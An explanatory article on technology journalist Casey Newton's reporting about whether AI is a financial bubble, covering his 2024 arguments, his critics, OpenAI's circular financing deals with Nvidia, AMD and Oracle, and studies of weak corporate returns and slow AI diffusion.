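# Casey Newton on whether AI is a bubble, 2025

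## Newton's definition of a bubble and his 2024 case that AI is real

Casey Newton is a technology journalist in San Francisco. He founded the newsletter Platformer in 2020, after years as Silicon Valley editor of the news site The Verge. In his online biography, *Casey Newton*, he puts its readership at more than 200,000 a week. With Kevin Roose, then a columnist at The New York Times, he hosted the Times podcast Hard Fork, which started in 2022 as a general technology show and turned to AI as that industry boomed, as Roush noted in *Roose, Newton sign with talent agency* (2026). In 2025 Newton reported on fears that investment in AI had become a bubble. He took the fears seriously but still held that the technology works and will matter. Both parts of that position go back to two pieces he wrote in 2024, an August column defining a bubble and a December essay arguing that AI is "real".

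In January 2025 Newton's boyfriend started work as a software engineer at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. Newton states in Platformer's *Ethics policy* that the two live together and share household expenses but otherwise keep separate finances, that they got engaged in February 2026, and that he owns no individual stocks. He links to this statement at the top of any column mainly about Anthropic, its competitors or the AI industry. For example, his 2026 column *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will* has the line "My fiancé works at Anthropic" above its first paragraph. The job matters here because Anthropic is one of the private companies whose valuation is in dispute, and a crash could cost Newton's household an income. Both 2024 pieces predate the job, the later one by about a month, so it cannot explain how he came to his view, though it could make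 the view harder to give up.

### What counts as a bubble

On a Monday in August 2024, technology stocks lost a combined $800 billion. The hedge fund Elliott Management had told clients that big technology stocks, including the chip maker Nvidia's, were in "bubble land", and doubted that demand for Nvidia's AI chips would last. That week Newton replied in *Yes we’re in an AI bubble. But actually, we’re not* that whether AI is a bubble depends on the definition. He defined a bubble as public stocks and private valuations being "inflated far beyond the profits they will ever deliver", which sets up a crash when speculators pull out. His standard example was the dot-com crash.

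Because the definition includes the word "ever", only a permanent shortfall counts as a bubble, and nobody can observe one in advance. Current losses and a long wait for profit are not evidence of a bubble. A company may also go on to earn a great deal and still have been part of a bubble, if its investors paid a price that assumed far higher profits.

Newton gave three reasons to suspect a bubble, starting with the gap between spending and profit. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had raised their AI spending to a combined $106 billion in the first half of 2024, and some analysts expected $1 trillion over five years. To earn that back, the companies would need vast numbers of paying customers, but most businesses were only running small trials. AI also has thinner margins than other software. Every chatbot answer uses compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models, so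 costs rise with use in a way that Google's search costs do not.

He then turned to startups that had given up. Character.AI had raised $150 million, Adept $415 million and Inflection $1.525 billion, and their founders had left for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, respectively. The investors got their money back with a modest premium, but venture capital funds depend on a few companies returning ten times the stake. Newton quoted Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, as saying that if this is the best outcome for very well-funded AI companies, a standalone, profitable one may be too hard to build. Part of the problem was unrelated to AI, since regulators had grown hostile to mergers and closed off the usual way for a startup to sell itself.

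The remaining reason was that innovation seemed to be slowing. OpenAI's large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, had improved startlingly from GPT-2 to GPT-3. GPT-4 was faster and made fewer things up, but people used it for much the same purposes, and there were signs that adding more training data brought smaller gains.

Against all this Newton set four considerations:

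- Technology companies often lose money for years. Amazon took nine years to turn a profit, and Uber reported its first full-year profit 15 years after its founding.
- Startups fail all the time without taking their industry down. The image generator Midjourney was reportedly profitable from its earliest days and expected $200 million in revenue in 2023.
- Developers had not exhausted the models they already had. Google DeepMind had just reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of gold, and had built a robot that beat every beginner it met at table tennis.
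- People adopt new technology slowly. Newton credited this point to Roose, who had told him about microwave ovens: invented in 1947, they were in 1 percent of American homes by 1971 and did not reach 90 percent until 1997.

Apart from the point about startups, these are all reasons why profits might arrive late. They address the "ever" in his definition fairly well, but they do little to show whether the price was reasonable, because none of them indicates how large the late profits would have to be to justify what investors were paying. Amazon and Uber are also survivors, and it would be just as easy to list companies that lost money for a decade and then closed. Newton noted that the end of near-zero interest rates had made long losses harder to finance.

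Newton thought the giants were safer than startups. They could afford to spend billions on new models and subsidize AI services while costs came down. Even if nobody ever found a profitable use for generative AI, he wrote, their businesses in e-commerce, advertising and hardware would prevent a true collapse. Startups had no such businesses to fall back on. Most venture funds were diversified enough to survive, but he expected their investors to be "really disappointed".

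That argument is sound about who would go bankrupt but weaker about whether there was a bubble, because Newton's definition is about share prices, and shareholders can lose much of their money even if the company survives. His verdict also depended on the giants paying for AI out of other, profitable businesses, and he reached it before the 2025 deals tied several very large companies to OpenAI's fortunes.

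### Investment as evidence of value

Newton returned to the subject in December, after attending the Curve, a Berkeley conference for AI engineers, safety researchers and policy people. He had noticed that the critics of AI there had little in common with the ones he read online. In Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* he sorted them into two camps. The outside critics, as he described them, hold that "AI is fake and sucks". The insiders, who build or study the systems, believe that AI is real and dangerous, and he sided with them. He used "AI" to mean generative AI and the language models underneath it, and "real" to mean a genuine innovation that will likely sustain a large and profitable industry.

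Newton's claim that AI is "real" was therefore partly financial, as was the conclusion of the skeptics he was criticizing. By his account, they reason that language models predict text without understanding it, that making them bigger has begun to yield less, and that these limits are permanent, so Silicon Valley will probably never recoup its investment. Newton thought this view was falsely comforting, because people who keep hearing that AI is a bubble about to pop will not prepare for the harm it can do. As an example of harm already under way, he cited an interview about attackers' use of generative AI in which Amazon's chief security officer, CJ Moses, said that attempted attacks on the company had risen from about 100 million to 750 million a day within six or seven months.

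Newton offered three kinds of evidence that AI is real. ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users, and technology companies planned to spend a quarter of a trillion dollars on AI infrastructure in 2025. He found AI's applications the most persuasive evidence, and listed ten from 2024. An Australian bank had halved its customers' losses to scams, a program had detected tuberculosis from the sound of a patient's voice, and another had helped piece together fragments of the Epic of Gilgamesh.

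Usage and applications are good evidence that people benefit from the technology, but weaker evidence of profit. As Newton had explained in August, each additional chatbot user adds to costs, and most of the items on his list had no revenue attached.

Investment stops being a reliable guide to value in a bubble, so the argument from spending needs scrutiny. In Platformer, Newton granted that venture capitalists expect more failures than successes and sometimes get a whole sector wrong, as with clean energy technology in the 2000s and with crypto. But he thought that, on average, the industry was usually right, and so its plans signaled that it had "already seen something real".

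Heavy spending does little to show whether AI is a bubble, because companies are about as likely to invest heavily in a bubble as in a technology that will repay the money. The industry's average record does not help either, since it consists mostly of ordinary, separate bets. The relevant comparison is with the times when nearly everyone bet on the same sector at once, which include Newton's exceptions, clean energy and crypto.

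His August column also contained a reason for companies to spend without knowing whether AI will pay off. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had told investors that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically higher than overinvesting". Suppose staying in the race costs a company C, AI succeeds with probability p, and dropping out would cost the company G in future profits if AI succeeds. The company should spend whenever p × G is greater than C. If G is ten times C, any chance of success above 10 percent is enough. An outsider can therefore infer from the spending only that the company's executives put the odds above that threshold, not that they expect success. And when four companies spend because each fears the other three, their decisions are not independent opinions about whether AI will succeed.

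Even so, the spending is some evidence that AI is real. Executives see usage figures and unreleased models that outsiders do not, and they would hardly commit such sums to something they knew to be useless. Their spending supports the "genuine innovation" part of Newton's definition of "real". It gives much weaker support to the part about a large and profitable industry, which the bubble question depends on.

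### What the critics answered

The replies came within days. Some objections were about what the models can do, and others were about money. Newton had given far more space to the first kind.

Newton's main target was Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, who had spent years publishing questions that OpenAI's models got wrong. Newton pointed out that GPT-4 correctly answered the prompts that had defeated GPT-2 and GPT-3. Marcus had replied by email that developers often train new models on the examples he publishes, and that the models still fail on slight variations. He said that fixing a particular error is different from building a system that no longer makes that kind of error. Marcus added in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that the weaknesses he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis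 had described in 2020, including in reasoning about causes and physical objects, persisted as classes of error. He also suspected that several of the applications on Newton's list did not use generative AI, or used it only as one component, which would make them poor evidence for the technology receiving the money.

Marcus also objected that Newton had credited him with views he did not hold. He expected human-level AI to arrive eventually, though not soon, and thought language models would remain as one tool among several. He separately doubted the business because the models lacked a "moat", meaning anything to stop competitors from copying them and driving down prices. Others objected to the division into two camps. Benjamin Riley, an education writer, counted at least nine groups of skeptics, as Willison (2024) noted in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*. Newton stood by his framing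 in a follow-up, Platformer's *What I learned from the “AI is fake and sucks” debate*.

Events have favored Newton on capability. The model results in this exchange are now out of date, and by late 2026 the leading systems often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (2026) reports that by almost every metric AI progressed much faster from 2024 to 2026 than in the two years before, and that the price of GPT-4-quality output fell to about a thousandth of its original level. The slowdown that worried Newton in August, and that Marcus made central to his case, did not last. Marcus's distinction between an example and a class of errors is still a fair way to test a model, but it no longer supports a forecast that progress is running out.

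The objections about money do not depend on that forecast. The technology writer Edward Ongweso Jr. (2024), in *The phony comforts of the AI industry's useful idiots*, complained that Newton looked at how many people used chatbots but never asked why companies offered them on such terms, or how they fitted into a business model. Marcus, in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, quoted another passage in which Ongweso similarly complained that Newton had cited the quarter-trillion dollars without looking into what it was being spent on. This is the most direct reply to the argument from spending, and it is fair, because Newton had discussed margins and returns in August but left them out in December.

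Dave Karpf, a George Washington University professor who described himself as generally a fan of Newton's, combined the two kinds of objection. In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, he wrote that AI is real but the hype is manufactured. When OpenAI head Sam Altman says that his product will "solve all of physics", Karpf sees the prediction as a way to raise money, which Altman will not have to return if physics stays unsolved. Karpf added that $20 subscriptions cannot repay the investment. The return has to come from upending large industries such as medicine and law, so it matters a great deal whether the systems can do a radiologist's or a lawyer's work. If Karpf is right about the predictions, Newton's signal is even weaker, because part of the spending reflects sellers' promises rather than what buyers had seen for themselves.

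Ed Zitron, a public relations consultant, was one of the most vocal proponents of the view that AI is a bubble. Early in 2025, in his newsletter Where's Your Ed At, he used press reports to estimate that OpenAI had spent $9 billion in 2024 to bring in $4 billion. He denied that generative AI was a "real" industry, by which he meant one with several competing companies, sustainable revenue and widely used products. Newton used the word in a similar sense, so the two disagreed much more about the evidence than about the definition. Zitron also claimed that OpenAI loses money on every prompt, even from paying customers, which would mean that growth increases its losses. That claim is hard to reconcile with his own figures, which put the cost of running the models at $2 billion, half of revenue, and showed a loss after he added the cost of training them.

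Zitron later obtained leaked audited figures for OpenAI. Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case*, published in June 2026, compares them with his claim. In 2024 OpenAI took in $3.7 billion and spent $2.65 billion serving customers, a gross margin of 28 percent. In 2025 it took in $13.07 billion and spent $7.5 billion serving them, a margin of 43 percent. Customers as a whole therefore paid more than they cost to serve, so Zitron was wrong on that point. He was right that the company was losing enormous sums, mostly because of research and training new models. Its operating loss was $8.78 billion in 2024 and $20.92 billion in 2025. The $5.57 billion left in 2025 after serving customers would not have covered that year's $5.73 billion in sales and marketing costs.

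## Data center spending and circular deals

In August 2025, while OpenAI was running up those losses, Sam Altman had dinner with Newton and nine other reporters in San Francisco. A week earlier, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and angered many users by withdrawing its older models. In Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, Newton welcomed the invitation because technology companies rarely let reporters quote their chief executives over dinner, but he also saw it as damage control.

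When reporters asked whether AI was in a bubble, Altman answered "for sure", according to Transformer's *Bubbles can still change the world*. He thought investors as a whole were overexcited, and that AI was the most important thing to happen in a very long time. He found it irrational that startups with a handful of people and an idea were raising money at huge valuations. He said somebody would lose a phenomenal amount of money, though he did not know who, and many others would make a lot.

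Altman's examples were companies other than OpenAI, but OpenAI's employees were reportedly planning to sell shares at a price that valued it at $500 billion, about 38 times its revenue for that year. Newton defines a bubble by comparing prices with eventual profits, and by that standard OpenAI's valuation was as open to question as any small startup's.

Spending had grown a great deal since Newton's 2024 column, when four companies had spent $106 billion in half a year. The technology blog dshr (2025) quotes an estimate from The Economist that the five leading listed AI companies would put over $1 trillion into capital expenditure, mainly data centers, between 2024 and 2026, an average of more than $330 billion a year.

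The tech giants could pay for much of their data center spending out of other businesses, which is why Newton thought in 2024 that a true collapse was unlikely. OpenAI had no such business, but it still promised to spend more than a trillion dollars on infrastructure "long before such demand arrives", as Platformer put it in December 2025. It turned to its suppliers for part of the money.

### One gigawatt of the Nvidia deal

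In circular financing, a supplier invests in or lends to a customer, which spends the money on the supplier's products, directly or through other companies. The largest example of 2025 was a letter of intent between OpenAI and Nvidia, which OpenAI (2025) announced on September 22. OpenAI would build at least 10 gigawatts of data centers with Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as each gigawatt came into use. (The industry measures data centers by the electric power they draw. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.)

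For each gigawatt, the money would move like this:

1. OpenAI and its partners raise the money for a site and build it.
2. They buy or lease the chips and systems from Nvidia.
3. Once the site is running, Nvidia pays OpenAI $10 billion and receives shares in return. Bisnow's *Nvidia To Invest $100B In OpenAI For 10-Gigawatt Data Center Build-Out* gives the size of the instalment.
4. OpenAI puts the $10 billion toward its next site, and some of it returns to Nvidia as payment for more chips.

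Datamation's *Nvidia and OpenAI Sign $100B Partnership for AI Ambitions* puts the cost of one gigawatt of data center capacity at $50–60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. The rest of the table is calculated from these figures.

| | One gigawatt | Ten gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $50–60 billion | $500–600 billion |
| Payments to Nvidia for chips and systems | $35 billion | $350 billion |
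| Nvidia's investment in OpenAI | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| Money needed from elsewhere | $40–50 billion | $400–500 billion |
| Nvidia's receipts minus its investment | $25 billion | $250 billion |

Nvidia's money would therefore cover at most a fifth of the cost. The other $40–50 billion needed for each gigawatt is three to four times OpenAI's 2025 revenue, so most of it would have to come from lenders and other investors. Because Nvidia would pay the first instalment only after the first gigawatt was running, OpenAI and its partners would have to finance all of that gigawatt themselves.

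The arrangement resembles a discount. Nvidia supplies $35 billion of equipment for $25 billion in cash and $10 billion in OpenAI shares. Nvidia receives the full price if the shares keep their value, but if they become worthless, it has in effect sold the equipment at a 29 percent discount. Its reported sales would not show that discount, because a company books the full sale as revenue and the shares as an investment, not as a cost of the sale.

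Nvidia's backing also makes borrowing cheaper. *Nvidia’s $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question* (Kahn, 2025) reports that startups had often paid as much as 15 percent to finance data centers, while a company like Microsoft paid 6 to 9 percent. It adds that Nvidia's support could let OpenAI borrow at closer to Microsoft's rate. On $40 billion of debt, the difference between 15 and 9 percent is $2.4 billion a year. Leasing the chips would help OpenAI further, since Nvidia would bear the loss as they fell in value. Nvidia could also be left with unwanted chips if demand fell short.

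### Oracle, AMD and the question of demand

The same month, OpenAI signed a $300 billion data center contract with Oracle, a software company that also rents out computing. *Tech Things*, from 12 Grams of Carbon, quotes Bloomberg describing the resulting loop, in which Oracle spends billions on Nvidia chips for OpenAI's sites while Nvidia invests in OpenAI. The contract is worth about 23 times OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Oracle has to pay for much of the construction before it collects rent, so its shareholders and lenders could lose money if OpenAI cannot pay.

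In October OpenAI made a deal that could give it about 10 percent of its chip supplier AMD, Nvidia's smaller rival. OpenAI agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD chips, starting with one gigawatt in the second half of 2026. AMD's stock rose more than 30 percent on the day of the deal, according to a CNBC report quoted in Daring Fireball's *Linked List* (2025). The stake takes the form of a warrant, a right to buy shares later at a set price. Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026) gives the terms as up to 160 million shares at one cent each, so OpenAI would pay $1.6 million for all of them. OpenAI would get the shares in stages, and the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2025) described the deal as heavily structured, with many targets and tranches.

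This too is a discount, and AMD's existing shareholders pay for it, because each new share reduces their portion of the company. The jump in the stock suggests they thought the order was worth the dilution. But the jump also made the warrant more valuable, and OpenAI could sell the shares to help pay for the chips. Part of the purchase would then depend on investors staying enthusiastic about it. Axios' *OpenAI's massive AMD deal* (2025) noted that critics called such arrangements a "shell game".

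Vendor finance is common in many industries. Carmakers, for example, lend to people who buy their cars. This is ordinary business when the customer has a use for the product and a way to pay that does not depend on the supplier. It disguises weak demand when the customer has too few paying customers of its own and would not have bought without the supplier's money. Round-tripping is the extreme case. Kahn's example is the fiber-optic company Global Crossing, which paid other companies for services while they agreed to buy equipment from it for exactly the same amount. Such a swap raises reported sales although neither side gains any money.

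The Nvidia plan was not round-tripping, because most of the $35 billion per gigawatt would come from outside Nvidia and OpenAI already had more than 700 million weekly users. However, much of the outside money would come from lenders and investors, whose willingness to pay shows only that they expect demand. If the market is in a bubble, those expectations are what is most likely to be wrong.

The deal was also modest beside Nvidia's other sales. UBS's *Should recent AI financing deals be a cause for concern?* estimated that it would supply up to 13 percent of Nvidia's projected 2026 revenue of $272 billion, or $35 billion from one gigawatt. Kahn recalls that shortly before the dot-com crash, the telecom equipment makers Cisco and Nortel had extended customers financing worth more than 10 percent of their own annual revenue. By that measure, which counts the financing rather than the sales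 it produced, Nvidia's first $10 billion would be under 4 percent of its revenue. These figures are reassuring about Nvidia's dependence on this deal, but it had many others, some too small to appear separately in its accounts.

Some of the smaller deals are harder to defend. Nvidia had promised to buy up to $6.3 billion of computing capacity that CoreWeave, a cloud company in which it owned about 7 percent, could not sell to other customers. It had also agreed to pay another cloud company, Lambda, $1.3 billion over four years to rent back about 10,000 Nvidia chips, which Lambda had bought with loans secured by the chips. Nvidia may well have needed the computing, but neither contract is evidence of demand from anyone else.

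### Newton's October column

Newton discussed the new signs of a bubble in an early October column in Platformer, subtitled "The numbers are all mostly going up. The worries are, too". He wrote about "weird financial tricks", and his examples of trouble included startups that had miscounted their recurring revenue and the trading app Robinhood, which had offered tokenized "equity" in OpenAI.

Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is subscription income expressed as a yearly rate. A startup that takes in $1 million in a month can report ARR of $12 million. If half of that month's income came from trials that customers will not renew, the true figure is $6 million. An investor who pays 30 times ARR would then value the company at $360 million instead of $180 million because of the miscount, rather than any new optimism about AI. Such miscounting is a useful warning sign because private investors rely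 on ARR when a young company has no profits.

Robinhood's tokens tracked OpenAI's value but gave their holders no shares in the company, and OpenAI disowned them. They show that small investors were eager to bet on a private company, but offer little evidence about whether OpenAI was overvalued. The sums involved were also tiny compared with the data center contracts.

Newton also reported the industry's response that the worries were mostly overblown. The following month, the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz called a demand problem in five years "quite absurd", and Mary Callahan Erdoes of JPMorgan Chase called talk of a bubble "a crazy concept", according to OPB's *Here’s why concerns about an AI bubble are bigger than ever* (2025). But not everyone in the industry agreed. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, spoke of "an industrial bubble", and OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, thought AI was in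 a bubble, as Thompson noted in *Why AI Is Not a Bubble* (2025).

Horowitz's reply addresses whether customers will want AI, but not the worry about financing, since a company can have eager customers and still owe more than they will ever pay it. OpenAI's commitments made the financing problem more pressing than it was when Newton defined a bubble in 2024.

### Systemic risk and the "backstop"

Newton and Roose discussed those commitments in the October 10 episode of the Hard Fork podcast, *ChatGPT's Platform Play + a Trillion-Dollar GPU Empire* (2025). They covered OpenAI's plan to pay for roughly a trillion dollars of chips through fundraising, vendor finance and product revenue, and the danger that such closely connected companies would fail together. They also discussed how much American economic growth had come to depend on data centers.

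If OpenAI's revenue fell short and it could not pay Oracle, the damage could spread. Oracle would have half-finished sites, debts to service and no reason to order more chips. Nvidia would lose those sales just as its OpenAI shares lost their value. Cloud companies that had borrowed against their chips would find them worth less, because others would be selling too, and their lenders would take losses. Even a company that lent carefully could suffer, because the same shortfall in demand would hit its customers, investments and collateral at once.

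The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that US growth in the first half of 2025 would have been 0.1 percent without data centers, Fortune (2026) reported. His figure shows how much of the measured growth came from data center spending. It is a poor guide to what would have happened without the boom, because some of the money, workers and electricity would have gone to other uses. A sudden stop would be more harmful than a boom that never started, because those resources take time to move.

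In November OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in an interview at a Wall Street Journal event that the company wanted banks, private equity and perhaps the government to support its infrastructure. She described this support as "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she said "Exactly". Newton's colleague Ella Markianos reported the exchange in Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*. Within hours Friar wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that the word "backstop" had muddied her point. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said that there would be no federal bailout.

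Altman then wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers. He said the loan guarantees under discussion were for companies building chip plants in the United States, as Evans noted that week. But a month earlier, Altman had told the economist Tyler Cowen that when something gets big enough, the federal government is "kind of the insurer of last resort". He now said he had meant catastrophes, such as an AI-run cyberattack on critical infrastructure, not rescuing a company. Markianos observed that OpenAI was still proposing some kind of partnership with the government.

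Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, thought the comparison with the bank rescues was mistaken because technology companies fail all the time and none is too big to fail. He is probably right that the public could do without any particular AI company. Any case for a rescue would more likely rest on the lenders and suppliers that had built for OpenAI.

### The deals by late 2026

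AMD's deal with OpenAI moved ahead slowly. In July 2026 AMD announced that its new AI servers were in full production and would ship within months, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026). On November 16 a small cloud company, TensorWave, agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD-based capacity for six years, about 8 percent of the planned 6 gigawatts, as Dina reported in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026). Nexithon Technologies points out that TensorWave was running only 35 megawatts at the time and would deliver nothing under the contract until 2027. Despite the slow construction, Scott (2026) valued the AMD stock that OpenAI stood to acquire under its warrant at roughly $72.6 billion in late November.

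In early 2026, Nvidia's $100 billion plan became a $30 billion purchase of OpenAI shares, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). By summer, Nvidia was discussing a guarantee of up to $250 billion for a 10-gigawatt data center campus in Ohio that OpenAI would lease. OpenAI had no investment-grade credit rating, so lenders would judge the debt by Nvidia's rating instead. Friar had described a similar arrangement in November, but with the government as guarantor instead of a supplier.

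Nvidia's shares fell 5 percent after the first report of the talks. In August, to address investors' concerns about its exposure, the company cut the proposed guarantee to less than $120 billion, covering half the project, according to Dina's *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (2026). Days later it agreed to support the campus with up to $105 billion, Deccan Chronicle reported in *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). OpenAI secured up to about 8 gigawatts there, with the first 800 megawatts due by 2028.

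The fall in Nvidia's shares is some evidence against a mania, since shareholders who ignored risk would not have objected. AMD's investors had reacted well in 2025, but AMD was gaining a major customer, while Nvidia was taking on more risk to keep one. A guarantee costs Nvidia nothing as long as OpenAI pays its rent. If OpenAI stops paying because demand for AI has fallen short, Nvidia will owe the rent just as its chip sales are falling.

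## Weak returns for companies that use AI

OpenAI can pay for its data centers only if its customers keep buying, and businesses will keep buying only if they get something for the money. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in August 2025, 71 percent of Americans were concerned about AI "putting too many people out of work permanently", according to Reuters' *Most Americans Fear AI* (2025). But according to a report from an MIT project that made news within a day of the poll, 95 percent of organizations were getting no return from generative AI. Newton discussed this contrast in Platformer's *Americans fear AI will take their jobs*, a headline that continues "but companies can’t quite get it to work".

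The findings seem to conflict, because software that nearly every company fails to profit from should not put many people out of work. In his subtitle, Newton presented the surveys as evidence about "the messy state of AI diffusion", meaning the spread of AI into ordinary use. The poll was about the future, while the MIT researchers studied the first half of 2025. Slow diffusion would resolve the conflict, because companies may struggle with a tool for years before they learn to replace workers with it. Newton used microwave ovens to make a similar point in his 2024 column.

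The poll question was about society as a whole, and people were less worried about their own households when Reuters/Ipsos asked a different question in June 2026. Rodriguez (2026), in *Half of Americans Fear AI Could Cost Their Household a Job*, reported that 53 percent feared AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, and 37 percent did not worry about this at all. Actual losses in 2025 were small. eWeek's *New Poll Finds 7 in 10 Americans Fear AI Job Loss* (2025) quoted an estimate that employers had cut 76,440 jobs so far that year as they turned to AI. Even if all of those jobs were American, that is about one US job in 2,000.

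The widespread job losses that the public fears are close to what investors hope for, because they would be evidence that AI companies' customers were getting a return. Wages are the largest cost that AI could reduce, and a company that replaced staff with cheaper software would normally see its profits rise, at least until competitors did the same. The 95 percent figure worried investors because it suggested that customers were not getting a return.

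### What the 95 percent figure measures

For *The GenAI Divide*, Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) interviewed representatives of 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. They produced the report with Project NANDA, an MIT group that builds infrastructure for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence). They labeled the findings preliminary, and the only reviewer they named was one of the four people listed on the cover. In an early story about the report, Fortune (2025) instead reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees.

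The researchers distinguished general chatbots such as ChatGPT from tools built for a particular task, and estimated how many organizations had reached each stage of adoption. The last row of this table is calculated from their figures.

| Share of organizations that | General chatbots | Task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 80% | 60% |
| Ran a pilot (a trial) | 50% | 20% |
| Implemented them successfully | 40% | 5% |
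| Succeeded, out of those that ran a pilot | 80% | 25% |

The well-known 95 percent figure counts every organization that did not successfully pilot a task-specific AI tool. Of every 100 organizations, 40 never investigated such a tool, 40 investigated one but ran no pilot, 15 ran a pilot that failed, and 5 ran one that succeeded. The failure rate among the 20 that ran pilots was thus 75 percent. For general chatbots, it was about 20 percent. The claim that 95 percent of AI pilots fail misreads the data, although Challapally and colleagues encouraged it by writing in their summary that "just 5% of integrated AI pilots" were extracting millions in value.

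The researchers also defined success loosely. In the adoption figures, a task-specific tool succeeded if users or executives had reported a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, success meant deployment beyond the pilot phase with measurable performance targets, and the researchers looked for a financial return six months after the pilot. Neither definition required company accounts. They called the figures "directionally accurate" and noted that they came from individual interviews, not official reporting. The claim of "zero return" in their summary is much stronger than this evidence can support, because an organization that had not measured its gains would look the same as one that had none.

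Six months was a short time to allow for results. The research ended in June 2025, so any pilot with six months of results must have finished by the end of 2024, before Anthropic released its programming agent, Claude Code. Large companies also took nine months or longer to go from pilot to full implementation. Challapally and colleagues acknowledged that the short period might understate success with complex systems.

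The sample was also small. If the 5 percent comes from the 52 organizations interviewed, it represents two or three of them. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 16 percent, and this sample was not random. The results are also hard to reconcile. Elsewhere in the report, customized tools reached deployment about 67 percent of the time when companies worked with an outside supplier and 33 percent when they built the tools themselves. Both rates are higher than the 25 percent in the table.

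The researchers also had a stake in how they explained the failures. They mainly blamed tools that do not remember or learn, and recommended agents that do, connected through frameworks that included NANDA. They warned that companies were running out of time to adopt such systems. The researchers' stake is a reason to want better evidence than interviews, though it does not make the interviews false.

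Rob Wiblin, of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, called the study "incredibly weak" in 2026. He said it had still contributed to a fall in the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy American stock index, and had produced one of the most cited statistics in the backlash against AI hype. Investors who sold because of the study were reacting to a finding that may have been based on two or three companies that succeeded and others that reported no result. On August 22, a few days after the Fortune story, Newton and Roose discussed the cases for and against a bubble on Hard Fork.

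The report does establish the more modest claim that in early 2025 many companies had tried specialized AI tools without getting them into regular use, and few could point to a profit from them. The tools could still be useful. If a chatbot saves an employee an hour a day but the employer neither sells more nor spends less on staff, the employee benefits while the employer's profit stays the same. One procurement executive at a drug company told the researchers that it was hard to justify a tool that sped up the team's work without directly changing revenue or costs.

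Much of the benefit also came from tools that the companies had not bought. Only 40 percent of companies had an official chatbot subscription, but workers at more than 90 percent regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs. One lawyer, whose firm had spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool, kept using ChatGPT for drafting because it gave better results. AI was still helping her even though her firm's purchase had failed, but this is only partly encouraging for investors because the product she preferred costs about $20 a month.

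The savings that companies reported came mostly from cutting outside contracts. Some saved $2–10 million a year by ending contracts for customer service and document processing, and others cut their spending on creative agencies by 30 percent. Broad layoffs were rare, but more than 80 percent of executives in technology and media expected to hire fewer people within two years. This supports Newton's pairing of the two surveys, since the same companies could have little profit from AI so far and still give workers a reason to worry.

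### How fast AI spreads

If weak returns are only a delay, it matters how long the delay lasts. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in an April 2025 essay that AI would take decades to transform society, as electricity did. When Narayanan came on the podcast that month, in Hard Fork's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a ‘Normal’ Technology? + HatGPT* (2025), Newton told Roose that the essay seemed "a much smarter, more nuanced kind of AI skepticism" than he sometimes saw online, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI is powerful and expect it to keep improving. Their view fits neither of the camps in Newton's 2024 essay.

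Their argument depends on separating stages that people often treat as one. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the essay, Narayanan lists them as invention, innovation and diffusion. Researchers first invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Diffusion begins with early adopters, who might use the editor to make simple apps, and finishes only when people and institutions have changed how they work. Better models speed up invention but do little to speed up diffusion, which may require retraining, reorganization or new laws.

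During the interview, one of the hosts objected that about 40 percent of American adults already used generative AI, and that ChatGPT had about 500 million users less than three years after its launch. Narayanan replied that these figures counted a person who asks for one limerick a week the same as someone who relies on AI all day. The study behind the 40 percent figure also measured time spent using AI, and found about one hour per working week. By that measure, he said, AI was spreading no faster than the personal computer had. Such light use has little effect on output. If AI saves a fifth of that hour, a worker gains 12 minutes in a 40-hour week, or 0.5 percent.

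In September Newton asked Narayanan and Kapoor whether AI's very quick spread through schools suggested that work would change faster than they expected. It is a good challenge to their theory, because schools are slow institutions, yet students changed how they did homework without waiting for permission.

The two argued their side of the wider dispute that month in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, writing that "deployment is not diffusion." A company can give a new feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, they wrote, but what matters is how many use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users turned to one on any given day. Most American doctors used AI, but often for chores such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12 percent of doctors asked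 it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

They conceded that AI feels faster than earlier technologies and said they had been wrong to dismiss that feeling as a bias. People came to the internet gradually, as computers got cheaper and connections improved. A new AI feature reaches everyone at once, so each person has to decide immediately whether to use it. They believed that people usually decide not to use it.

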